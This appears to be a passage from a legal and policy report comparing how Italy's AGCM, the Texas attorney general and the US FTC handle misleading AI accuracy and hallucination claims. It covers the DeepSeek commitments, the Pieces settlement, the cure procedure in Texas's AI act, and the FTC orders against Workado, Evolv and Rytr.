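AGCM welcomed DeepSeek's fourth measure, a commitment to reduce the hallucinations its models produce "on average in absolute value". It wrote that the three information measures were enough to settle the case and that the fourth went further, and called the commitment an experiment in the self-correction of AI models.

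However, neither the annex nor the decision specifies a baseline hallucination rate, a test, a target or a model version. DeepSeek listed four kinds of hallucination (search, rewriting, legal and behavioural) without defining any of them. "Rewriting" presumably refers to facts that a model adds while rephrasing a text, but the meaning of "behavioural" is unclear. A new model could improve on one kind and get worse on another, and AGCM would have no agreed way to combine the results.

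AGCM's phrase "in absolute value" suggests a count of hallucinations, while DeepSeek's annex refers to a hallucination *rate*. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and 6% contain a hallucination, 60,000 answers are bad. If a better model lowers the rate to 4% but the chatbot's growing popularity doubles the number of answers, 80,000 are bad, so the count rises even though the rate falls. "On average" may mean that AGCM was thinking of hallucinations per answer, in which case DeepSeek would have kept its promise in this example. But that average also depends on length, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. AGCM and DeepSeek would have to agree on what they were counting before anyone could measure a reduction.

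It is also unclear how much of the work was new. In this part of the annex, DeepSeek described much of it as already done, saying that it "has built" question-and-answer pairs, "has optimised" its reward model and "has equipped" its model with web search. AGCM restated much of this as work that DeepSeek would do. In its defence, DeepSeek had also told AGCM that it was already improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources. The staff workshops and a further set of question-and-answer pairs may therefore be the only clearly new measures.

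Elsewhere in the same decision, AGCM stressed that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user presses a button, and sometimes not even then, because it answers many questions from what it learned in training. The web search measure therefore does not help users who never press the button.

### What the promise means for newer models

DeepSeek has released newer models since the decision. The commitments appear to cover them, because AGCM made the commitments binding on the two DeepSeek companies without a time limit and referred to their "models" in the plural. The pre-training measure would also make little sense if it applied only to models that existed at the time of the decision, because a developer cannot filter the data for a model it has already trained.

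DeepSeek's obligation for each new model is less clear, and at least three readings are possible. Under the strictest, every model must hallucinate less than the one before it, so DeepSeek would break its promise by releasing a cheaper, faster model that was slightly less accurate. That seems more than it meant to accept. A milder reading compares new models with a model DeepSeek offered in 2025. That standard would become easier to meet each year if models in general improve, and AGCM would still need to choose between the model in use when it opened the case and the one in use when it closed it.

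On the third reading, DeepSeek only has to apply its methods, whatever the result. This fits the annex best, because the company promised a report showing that it had implemented the measures, not a numerical result. On this reading, it could release a model that hallucinates more than its predecessor and still comply, as long as it had filtered the data and trained against hallucinations.

If a new model were much worse, AGCM could try to reopen the case by arguing that the facts had changed. DeepSeek would have a good reply, since AGCM wrote that the warnings and translated terms were sufficient on their own. AGCM's position would be stronger if DeepSeek had abandoned the technical work altogether, because all four commitments are obligatory.

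The fourth commitment could still help people who don't see the banners. DeepSeek publishes its models openly, and according to AGCM's case against ScaleUp, DeepSeek was among the models that Nova AI advertised. Anyone using a DeepSeek model through another company's app sees that company's warning, or none, but would benefit if the model made fewer mistakes.

### After the deadlines

AGCM announced the outcome of all three cases on 30 April 2026. DeepSeek's report would have been due about two weeks earlier if the company received the decision on the day AGCM made it. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) states that permanent disclaimers "have therefore been added" below the chat windows, which is the closest thing to a public confirmation of compliance. AGCM did not mention receiving a report from DeepSeek or testing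 whether the company's chatbot had become more accurate.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a compliance report, a fine or a reopened case. This is weak evidence of whether the companies complied, because AGCM required them to report to it but not to publish anything. Anyone in Italy can check the banners by opening the chatbot, but outsiders must rely on AGCM to check DeepSeek's filtered data, staff workshops and reward model.

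Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, could still act. It has reserved the right to do so, and the commitments would not prevent it. AGCM had to ask AGCOM for an opinion because the practices took place online, and AGCOM declined in all three cases. It argued that chatbots which search the web work like search engines and so fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. AGCM replied that DeepSeek's search function is optional. To make the point, its staff typed the Italian for "Hi, how are you?" into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek said it was well and asked how they were. AGCM also argued that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law intact. AGCOM repeated its position in the Nova AI case in March 2026.

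### What AGCM gained and gave up

Speed is the usual argument for commitments. Mistral's lawyers wrote that theirs were precise, immediate and easy for AGCM to verify, and that a formal finding matters less when a company can quickly be brought to behave correctly. Mistral and ScaleUp did act quickly, but the dates suggest that the investigations prompted much of the change. Mistral added a warning to its web version in July 2025, within weeks of receiving AGCM's notice. ScaleUp added one on 1 October, two days after AGCM published its notice of the case. AGCM did not accept either company's commitments until 2026. The commitments added permanence, since either company could otherwise have removed its warning once AGCM lost interest.

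Commitments were also practical because AGCM could barely reach DeepSeek, which has no offices outside China. DeepSeek did not respond when AGCM tried to send it the opening notice in April 2025, so AGCM published the notice in its bulletin in June. A fine might have been difficult to collect, while the commitments at least produced Italian warnings. However, the same difficulty makes the commitments harder to enforce. If DeepSeek stopped complying, AGCM would have to try to fine a company with no Italian office, and it has not explained how it would suspend a website run from China.

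The best argument for this procedure is that it let AGCM ask for more than disclosure. If AGCM had found an infringement, DeepSeek could probably have ended it by writing a better notice. AGCM probably could not have ordered the company to build a more accurate model, so even a vague promise to improve accuracy went beyond what it could otherwise have obtained. A baseline would have made the promise far more useful with little extra effort. AGCM could have asked DeepSeek to report its hallucination rate on a fixed set of Italian questions before the decision and again after each major update.

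In exchange, AGCM left several legal questions open. Mistral had argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad, and that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. ScaleUp argued that its typical customer understands AI better than the average ChatGPT user and needs less warning. If AGCM had ruled on these points, other companies would know how much they must tell their users. Companies that disagree with AGCM can still make Mistral's arguments. *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cordone, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the DeepSeek decision, observes that the decision imposes no obligations on other providers but clearly indicates what AGCM considers adequate.

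AGCM imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), so the companies paid nothing for the period before they added adequate warnings. That is easier to defend for DeepSeek, whose chatbot was free, than for ScaleUp, which AGCM suspected of describing its paid subscriptions confusingly. Under the *Italian Consumer Code* (2005, AGCM's English version), ScaleUp's subscribers can sue for compensation, a price reduction or the end of the contract if an unfair practice harmed them. But without a finding from AGCM they would have to prove the unfair practice themselves, and few people would do that over an app subscription.

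The largest gap is that AGCM never asked how often the chatbots were wrong. It judged the warnings by their wording, language and position on the screen. A warning that answers "may contain inaccuracies" is equally true of a chatbot that errs once in a hundred answers and one that errs once in three. Another developer could copy Mistral's two sentences, translate its terms into Italian and expect AGCM to be satisfied, however unreliable its model was.

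## Texas: an error-rate settlement and a 60-day cure law

Unlike AGCM, the Texas attorney general has challenged a company over its AI's advertised error rate. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records for medical staff. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which are equal. In September 2024 Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement over the figures, which he called "likely inaccurate".

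At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and Pieces had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries across all its clients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate counted summaries with a severe error, at most about 54 of those 5.4 million would contain one. If the true rate were one in 1,000, about 5,400 would. The difference matters to a hospital deciding how carefully its doctors should check each summary. Unlike the FTC in the Workado case, Paxton's office doesn't seem to have published its own error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the advertised figure was wrong, or by how much.

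The word "severe" is also open to interpretation. Omitting a drug allergy is presumably severe and getting a ward number wrong presumably isn't, but many errors fall in between. A company that classifies its own errors can lower its severe-error rate by narrowing what it counts as severe, without changing the software.

### What Pieces agreed to

Paxton relied on the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's general law against misleading business practices. Pieces signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which works much like a consent order. In late August 2024, the two sides asked a district court to approve it. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, expected approval within weeks. The terms run for five years, through 2029.

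Most of the settlement's terms concern disclosure. Pieces must present its metrics clearly in its advertising and may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. Rangel adds that the ban also covers the metrics and the methods for measuring them. The company must also warn current and future customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses or misuses of its products, and tell them what type of data and models it used in training. If the state asks about compliance, Pieces has 30 days to answer.

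Lawyers' accounts differ on the role of an outside auditor. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), a post on a Squire Patton Boggs law blog, describes a duty to publish metrics supported by an independent auditor's findings. Rangel, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, lists the disclosure duties without mentioning an auditor. If the audit is compulsory, Texas obtained an outside check on whether the company's claim is true, which AGCM did not ask of DeepSeek. If it is optional, Pieces can keep publishing its own figures as long as it can back them up.

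Pieces paid no civil penalty, as Privacy World confirms, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The company stressed that it had signed an assurance, not a financial settlement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing, maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the dispute.

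Neither law firm's account mentions a notice-and-cure clause, so Pieces probably has no set period to correct a breach and avoid the consequences. Section 17.58 of the deceptive trade practices law treats a breach of an assurance as initial evidence of a violation, which the company would have to rebut, so the state would start a second case in a stronger position than the first.

### What the AI act prohibits

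The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, after passing the House by 146 votes to 3 and the Senate by 31 to 0 (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*). According to Ferraro and Saber's *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (2025), an earlier version would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems extensively, but the legislature cut it back to a few intentional harms.

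The final text prohibits developing or deploying AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also prohibits systems built or run with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of restricting constitutional rights. Another section covers child sexual abuse material, certain sexual deepfakes, and chatbots that impersonate children in sexual conversations. Collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans in breach of the state's existing biometric law is also a violation. Government bodies face additional rules, such as a ban on social scoring, and both they and healthcare providers must disclose certain uses of AI.

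None of these rules covers misleading capability or safety claims. A developer could invent an accuracy figure and still comply with the act, though the deceptive trade practices law would cover it.

The act also requires courts to presume that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. A company is not liable if someone else misuses its system, or if it discovers the violation itself through testing or feedback from others. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework. Read literally, this discovery defence doesn't require the company to fix the violation, so it can protect a company more fully than the cure procedure does.

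### Sixty days to correct a violation

The procedure usually starts when a consumer complains through an online portal on the attorney general's website. The attorney general may use the act's own power to demand information from the company only after such a complaint. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) notes that the state can still enforce the act over violations it discovers in investigations under other laws.

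If the attorney general concludes that a company has broken the act, the process is the same as in the chatbot example. The attorney general sends a written notice naming the provisions and can't sue for 60 days. If the company cures the violation in that time and sends a written statement confirming the cure, the supporting documents and any necessary policy changes, the state can't sue over the violation. The company is not protected if it only repairs its system or only sends the statement.

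A lender whose software deliberately rejects applicants of a certain religion could remove the rule, test the new version, send the attorney general the results and require a second person to approve future changes. The AI act doesn't define "cure", so it is unclear whether the lender would also have to reconsider the applicants it had already rejected. The state's privacy law, as reproduced by Public.Law, has a 30-day cure period and at least requires a company to tell a consumer that it has addressed the problem, if it has the consumer's contact details. The AI act has no such requirement.

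The 60-day wait applies to every action under the act, including a request for an injunction, with no exception for emergencies. If a company were deliberately using a chatbot to encourage users to kill themselves, the attorney general would have to wait two months to sue under the act, or use another law to stop it sooner.

### The penalty scale

A company that doesn't cure a violation owes the state a civil penalty:

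| What the court finds | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A curable violation | $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation |
| A breach of the company's cure statement | $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation |
| An uncurable violation | $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation |
| A continuing violation | $2,000 to $40,000 for each day |

The daily penalty may be the main threat. A company that continues a violation for 100 days could owe between $200,000 and $4 million, far more than the penalty for a single curable violation. The act doesn't specify whether the 60-day cure period counts towards that total, or how to count violations. If the lender's software rejected 5,000 people, a court might find one violation and set a penalty of $10,000, or find 5,000 violations and set a penalty of at least $50 million.

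Lying about a cure carries the same penalty range as ignoring the notice, the lowest in the act. It is less clear whether a relapse breaches the cure statement. The statement describes what a company has already done, so a lender that restored its old rule a year later could argue that the statement was true when sent. But the legislature's use of the word "breach", which applies to promises rather than descriptions, suggests that it expected the correction to last. If a court agreed with the lender, the state would have to treat the relapse as a new violation and wait another 60 days. The act doesn't limit how many times a company can use the cure procedure.

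If a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends it, the state agency that licenses a company or professional can add a penalty of up to $100,000 and suspend or revoke the licence.

### Curable and uncurable violations

The minimum penalty for an uncurable violation is eight times the minimum for a curable one, but the act defines neither term. A court decides whether a violation is curable only after the state has sued, so a company that has just received a notice has to guess. The state must wait 60 days before suing in either case.

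The act lists policy changes against future violations separately from the cure, which suggests that curing means dealing with the violation that has already happened. A court could instead decide that a violation is curable whenever the company can stop it. But a company can nearly always switch off an AI system, so almost every violation would be curable, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect.

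Companies can probably cure at least some deliberate violations. The state might argue that they can't, because nobody can undo having intended something. But most of the act's bans require intent, so on that reading the cure procedure would apply to little beyond the biometric and disclosure rules. The legislature wrote a detailed procedure, so it probably expected companies to use it more often than that.

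A more workable test is whether the company can still repair the consequences. A firm that collected face scans without consent can delete them, unless it has already sold them. The lender can reconsider its rejected applicants, although some will have lost the house they wanted to buy. A company that built a chatbot to encourage suicide cannot repair a user's death. Under this test, the same conduct may be curable in its first week and uncurable a year later, which would give companies a reason to look for violations before a notice arrives. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

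### The Pieces claim under each law

If a company advertised the same error rate today and the state had evidence that the true rate was one in 1,000, the attorney general could sue under the deceptive trade practices law for an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. In the state's view, it would not matter that the customers were hospitals. Bracewell and Syed (2026) explain in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that Texas claims the power to pursue a deceptive practice even if it reached no consumer and harmed nobody. Both are practising lawyers describing the state's position, which courts may not fully accept.

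Texas's deceptive trade practices law has no cure period. The state normally has to contact a company seven days before suing, but correcting the claim in that time doesn't block the suit. The penalty can also be small. If a court counted one violation for each of four hospitals, the company would owe at most $40,000. Evidence would cost both sides more, because supporting an error rate of one in 100,000 requires checking hundreds of thousands of summaries.

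Under the AI act, the case would fail at the notice, because the attorney general has to name a provision that the company broke and no provision covers accuracy claims. Finding a consumer to complain would also be difficult, because the act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, which excludes a hospital and a doctor at work. A patient could complain, but patients rarely see advertisements for hospital software. The healthcare disclosure rule might require the hospital to tell patients that it uses AI, but it doesn't set a standard for the software's accuracy.

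If the legislature extended the act to misleading claims, the company could delete the figure, revise its marketing policy and send in its statement within 60 days. Like Pieces, it would pay nothing. But the state could not insist on five years of disclosures or an auditor, because the cure would have removed its right to sue. Texas obtained those terms from Pieces under a law that did not let the company avoid a suit by curing the violation.

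An investigation under the act could still produce useful evidence about accuracy. The attorney general may ask for any metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and for the system's known limitations. A company that advertises one error rate and records another in its files would have to hand over both. But the investigation must concern a suspected violation of the act, and the act doesn't address whether the state could reuse the documents in an advertising case.

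### Enforcement in 2026

*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported that nobody had been sued or penalised under the act by 5 June 2026. Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026) noted that the complaint portal was not yet live in late May. The legislature had given the attorney general until 1 September to open it. Until it opened, he could not use the act's own power to demand information. No suit under the act appears to have been filed by early December.

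The act may still have had effects that aren't public, because a company that cures a violation in time never reaches court, and the act doesn't require the attorney general to publish his notices. Ferraro and Saber predicted that the state would review many companies and punish few. So far the state has publicly punished none, but only the attorney general's office knows how many it has reviewed.

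Texas brought a large case about AI safety claims in 2026, but under other laws. On 23 October Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the petition, which alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" and "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". The petition has one count under the deceptive trade practices law and one under a state law that protects children online. In a press release reprinted in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman for Lying* (2026), Paxton also complains that users don't learn of the risk of inaccurate answers. AGCM made a similar complaint about DeepSeek.

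The petition has no count under the AI act, although the act prohibits systems that encourage self-harm and its highest penalty per violation is 20 times that of the deceptive trade practices law. The most likely reason is that under the AI act Texas would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, while under the older law it can argue that the company misdescribed a product that did so by accident. Texas also doesn't have to wait 60 days to sue under the older law, and OpenAI can't end that suit with a cure statement.

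Texas wants the court to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT and to prohibit OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has reviewed its safeguards. This goes much further than the Pieces settlement, in which an auditor's findings affect what the company may advertise but not what it may sell. The state's claims remain allegations. OpenAI has defended its safety measures and said it supports practical standards for the industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*.

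Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Paxton was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok. The allegations against OpenAI could still be true, but an attorney general's motives also matter under the AI act, because it gives the attorney general almost exclusive power to enforce it and lets no private person sue. If the attorney general chooses not to send a company a notice, its 60-day cure period never begins.

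## The US Federal Trade Commission: penalties for breaking an order

The FTC doesn't have to warn a company and wait 60 days before acting, as the Texas attorney general must under the state's AI act. It can bring a case over a misleading claim even after the company withdraws the claim. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. Instead, it puts the company under an order, and the company risks a fine only if it breaks that order.

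### Why a first deception costs little

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices but provides no civil penalty for an ordinary first violation. The FTC can seek one from an advertiser that breaks a consent order or an FTC rule, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. That title refers to the 2024 maximum per violation, which rose to $53,088 in January 2025, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The maximum normally rises with inflation every year, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown left no price data for October 2025, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored an order for 100 days could owe up to about $5.3 million.

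Until 2021 the FTC could get customers their money back fairly easily. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and for many years it also used the section to obtain refunds. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Ferguson (2024) summarised the reasoning in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. An injunction orders someone to act or to stop, which is different from repaying money, and the section covers only a person who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, agreed with the decision.

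The FTC can still seek refunds under section 19, but the process is slower. Unless the company broke a rule, the FTC must first obtain a final order in its own proceedings. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that carelessly relied on someone else's test results might well avoid paying refunds under that standard.

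The main exceptions are the FTC's rules on particular practices, which allow civil penalties without a prior order. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists rules on telemarketing, "Made in USA" labels, and reviews and testimonials, as well as a law on online subscriptions. None of them is about AI accuracy, although an AI company could break one by inventing customer reviews. The FTC can also notify a company of practices it has already found unlawful in contested cases. A recipient that knowingly engages in one of them can owe a penalty for its first offence. The FTC has such a notice on substantiation, which could matter to an AI developer that has received it.

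Companies sometimes agree to pay in a settlement. Cox Media Group, a radio and television broadcaster, sold a marketing service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to find potential customers from conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that the claim was false. The Desk (2026) reported in August that the agency had finalised a payment of $880,000 from Cox and $25,000 from each of two marketing firms to partly refund Cox's customers. The FTC accused Cox of inventing a capability, which is easier to prove dishonest than exaggerating one. That may partly explain why Cox paid and Workado did not.

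Most first offenders therefore face, in effect, a conditional penalty with no cure period. The nearest thing to a cure notice is a warning letter. In October 2026 FTC staff began sending letters to 25 companies that market health plans or sell leads for them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). Staff alleged no wrongdoing and encouraged the companies to review their advertising. A recipient that cures a violation gets no protection from a later suit, unlike a company that cures one in Texas.

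### Workado's 98 percent

In 2025, the FTC brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, many of them about claims made to other businesses (Mondaq, 2026). The Workado case is one example.

Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or trained the detector's model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and published it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took its accuracy figure from their results on academic text. Workado never tested the detector on its customers' marketing copy.

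The students had also published results for non-academic text, and the FTC used those against Workado. At best, the model correctly classified 74.5% of a mix of human and AI texts. It caught 53.2% of the AI texts. The FTC doesn't appear to have run its own tests, and had little need to, because the evidence Workado relied on contradicted the company's advertisement.

The FTC wrote that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss", which is true only of the AI texts. If the students used equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures come from the same test, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have wrongly labelled half of them as AI. The detector's main weakness was that it missed AI text. This was a serious fault for Workado's customers, many of whom wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, because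 the detector would have wrongly labelled that copy as human nearly half the time.

Workado stopped making the claim around 21 June 2024. The FTC announced the settlement ten months later and issued the final order on 21 August 2025. If a cure law like Texas's had applied, removing the figure and submitting a statement could have ended the matter.

### What the order demands

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making any claim about how well a product detects AI content without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must have that evidence whenever it makes or repeats the claim, and the evidence must be sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quality and quantity. An old test result may therefore stop supporting a claim after Workado changes the model. The ban covers only detection products, so an unsupported claim about an AI writing tool would not breach the order, though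 it could be a new violation of the act.

The record-keeping rules are the most demanding part. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses, a record of how it kept training data out of the test, and its statistical analyses. These analyses include confusion matrices, tables showing how many items of each type a model classified correctly and incorrectly. A confusion matrix would have shown the gap between 74.5% and 53.2%. Workado must also keep evidence that casts doubt on a claim, including customer complaints, for five years after the claim last appears.

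Workado had 180 days to email everyone who had subscribed to the detector. The FTC wrote the email, which says that the company claimed 98% accuracy without proof and has stopped doing so. It doesn't mention either of the lower figures. It also doesn't offer a refund, although a customer who paid $49 a month for the whole year in which Workado sold the subscription would have spent almost $600.

Workado must send the FTC a compliance report, sworn under penalty of perjury, each year for four years. The first was due in August 2026 and the last will be due in 2029, although the order lasts until 2045. After the last report, the FTC can still require Workado to produce records within ten days or pose as a customer, but it has to start these checks itself.

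Outsiders will see little of this. The FTC's May 2025 summary of the proposed order included a duty to publish a description of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although a leftover cross-reference to it remains. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that Workado's evidence could include independent tests and that the order was already adequate. So Workado chooses the test, and the FTC examines that test only if it asks for the records.

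### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells Evolv Express, a scanner that uses AI to check people for weapons as they walk through. Strictly speaking, saying that the scanner detects weapons is a capability claim, but schools bought the scanners for safety, and an error could leave somebody hurt. The FTC said more than 800 schools in 40 states used them. It alleged that Evolv had promised that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

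In October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half the people without weapons set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 students would have had to search about 500 every morning. A setting that caught more knives also stopped more laptops and water bottles, so Evolv could not make its advertisements true just by adjusting the sensitivity.

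The FTC also objected that Evolv had advertised a test report from a research centre on stadium security as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv had helped to design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. An order that only required a company to get an outside test would not prevent this.

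A federal court entered the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), permanently bans unsupported claims about weapons detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs and test results for any Evolv product. Evolv owed only one routine compliance report, due after a year. Because a judge signed the order, a breach would be contempt of court, and the judge could order Evolv to compensate customers as well as punish it.

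Evolv paid nothing. Schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 got 60 days to cancel, though the order excluded any school that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more. Schools that cancelled would owe nothing further but could not recover what they had already paid. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that cancelling a contract is a form of redress that section 13(b) doesn't allow after *AMG*. Ferguson supported the term because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments, but he said it was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

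Most schools seem to have stayed with Evolv. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, a summary of a news report, describes strong customer loyalty and quotes a professor who saw real gains but "a big gap between the promises and the reality". Some schools may have found the scanners useful despite the exaggerated claims, while others may have had no replacement ready.

### Suspended judgments

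When the FTC wins money, the defendant often can't pay all of it. The two sides may agree on a judgment for the full amount and suspend most of it once the defendant has paid what it can afford. The FTC relies on sworn financial statements to decide how much the defendant can afford. If the defendant hid an asset or misstated its value, the FTC can ask the court to lift the suspension, and the full amount becomes due.

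In a recent case unrelated to AI, Premier Franchising Group, which sold martial arts franchises, accepted a judgment of $3,875,424 in October 2026, partly suspended once it pays $650,000 (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Updates*, 2026). The FTC had accused it of breaking the Franchise Rule, one of the rules whose violation can lead to refunds. If the company's financial statements prove false, it could owe about $3.2 million more.

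A suspended judgment is a deferred sanction, like the suspension of Tesla's dealer licence, but whether it takes effect depends on the company's honesty about its finances, not on its advertising. If Premier Franchising made misleading claims again, it would breach the order and face a separate action, but the $3.2 million would stay suspended.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, can seek penalties in its first case against a company. In 2024 it obtained $400,000 in civil penalties from two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over claims about their use of AI. It brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). GenesisAI, a startup that planned a marketplace for AI models, settled over claims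 about its revenue, valuation and customer demand. Its former chief executive agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000, plus interest. The other two cases, against Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, are pending. Cryptoaiml advertised trading signals with 98% accuracy, close to Workado's figure, but the SEC alleges that it had no trading platform. The SEC alleges fraud on investors in these cases, so they don't show how it would treat an honest company that chose its test badly.

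### Rytr and the life of an order

The FTC can end a 20-year order long before it expires. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose uses included drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool helped people deceive shoppers, and that December it issued a consent order banning Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside.

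The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons for setting aside the Rytr order. First, the complaint had not described a violation. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any fraud. Ferguson had argued that the original theory would make the makers of pencils and printers liable too. Second, an order not based on a violation placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The White House had told the FTC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to review all its orders for such burdens, and this was the first order the FTC set aside as a result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

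Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, had supported the ban in 2024 because the tool could produce convincing but wholly fabricated reviews. The legal argument against the ban is serious, but the way the FTC reversed it should worry anyone who relies on these orders. The agency cited no new facts about Rytr, but its membership and the government's policy had changed. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025) notes that only two of the FTC's five seats were filled when it acted. Rytr consented, so nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the ban. The FTC also maintains that it needs no stronger public interest to reopen an order than to issue one.

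Workado's order looks less likely to be changed. The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool, and the FTC said in the same document that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Ferguson also voted for the orders against Workado and Evolv. Evolv's is harder to change because the FTC would have to persuade a judge.

### Could a corrected model be deceptive?

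In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that could affect how companies correct their models. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's outputs away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI act. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the agency is concerned that a company might suppress a correct result to avoid liability for outcomes that fall more heavily on a protected group.

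Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal extends deception beyond what a company says about a product to how it designs the model. Correcting a model could therefore itself be a violation.

The risk is small for most of the corrections described so far. A developer that trains its chatbot to invent fewer facts, as DeepSeek promised in Italy, brings its outputs closer to what users expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains that the proposal also treats hallucinations differently from deliberate steering, because hallucinations generally result from the limits of the technology.

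Corrections for bias are harder to classify. Suppose a company sells software that picks "the best candidates" for a job, and finds that it ranks women too low because it learned from a firm that rarely hired them. If the company retrains it on better evidence of who does the job well, the software becomes both fairer and more accurate. If the company instead makes the software recommend equal numbers of men and women regardless of its predictions, the FTC might call that steering. The two corrections could look identical from outside the company. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* notes that the agency has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

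Under the proposal, the software company could comply by telling employers prominently, and not in its terms of service, that it balances its recommendations. A company that changes its model for any purpose other than accuracy would be wise to change its advertising at the same time.

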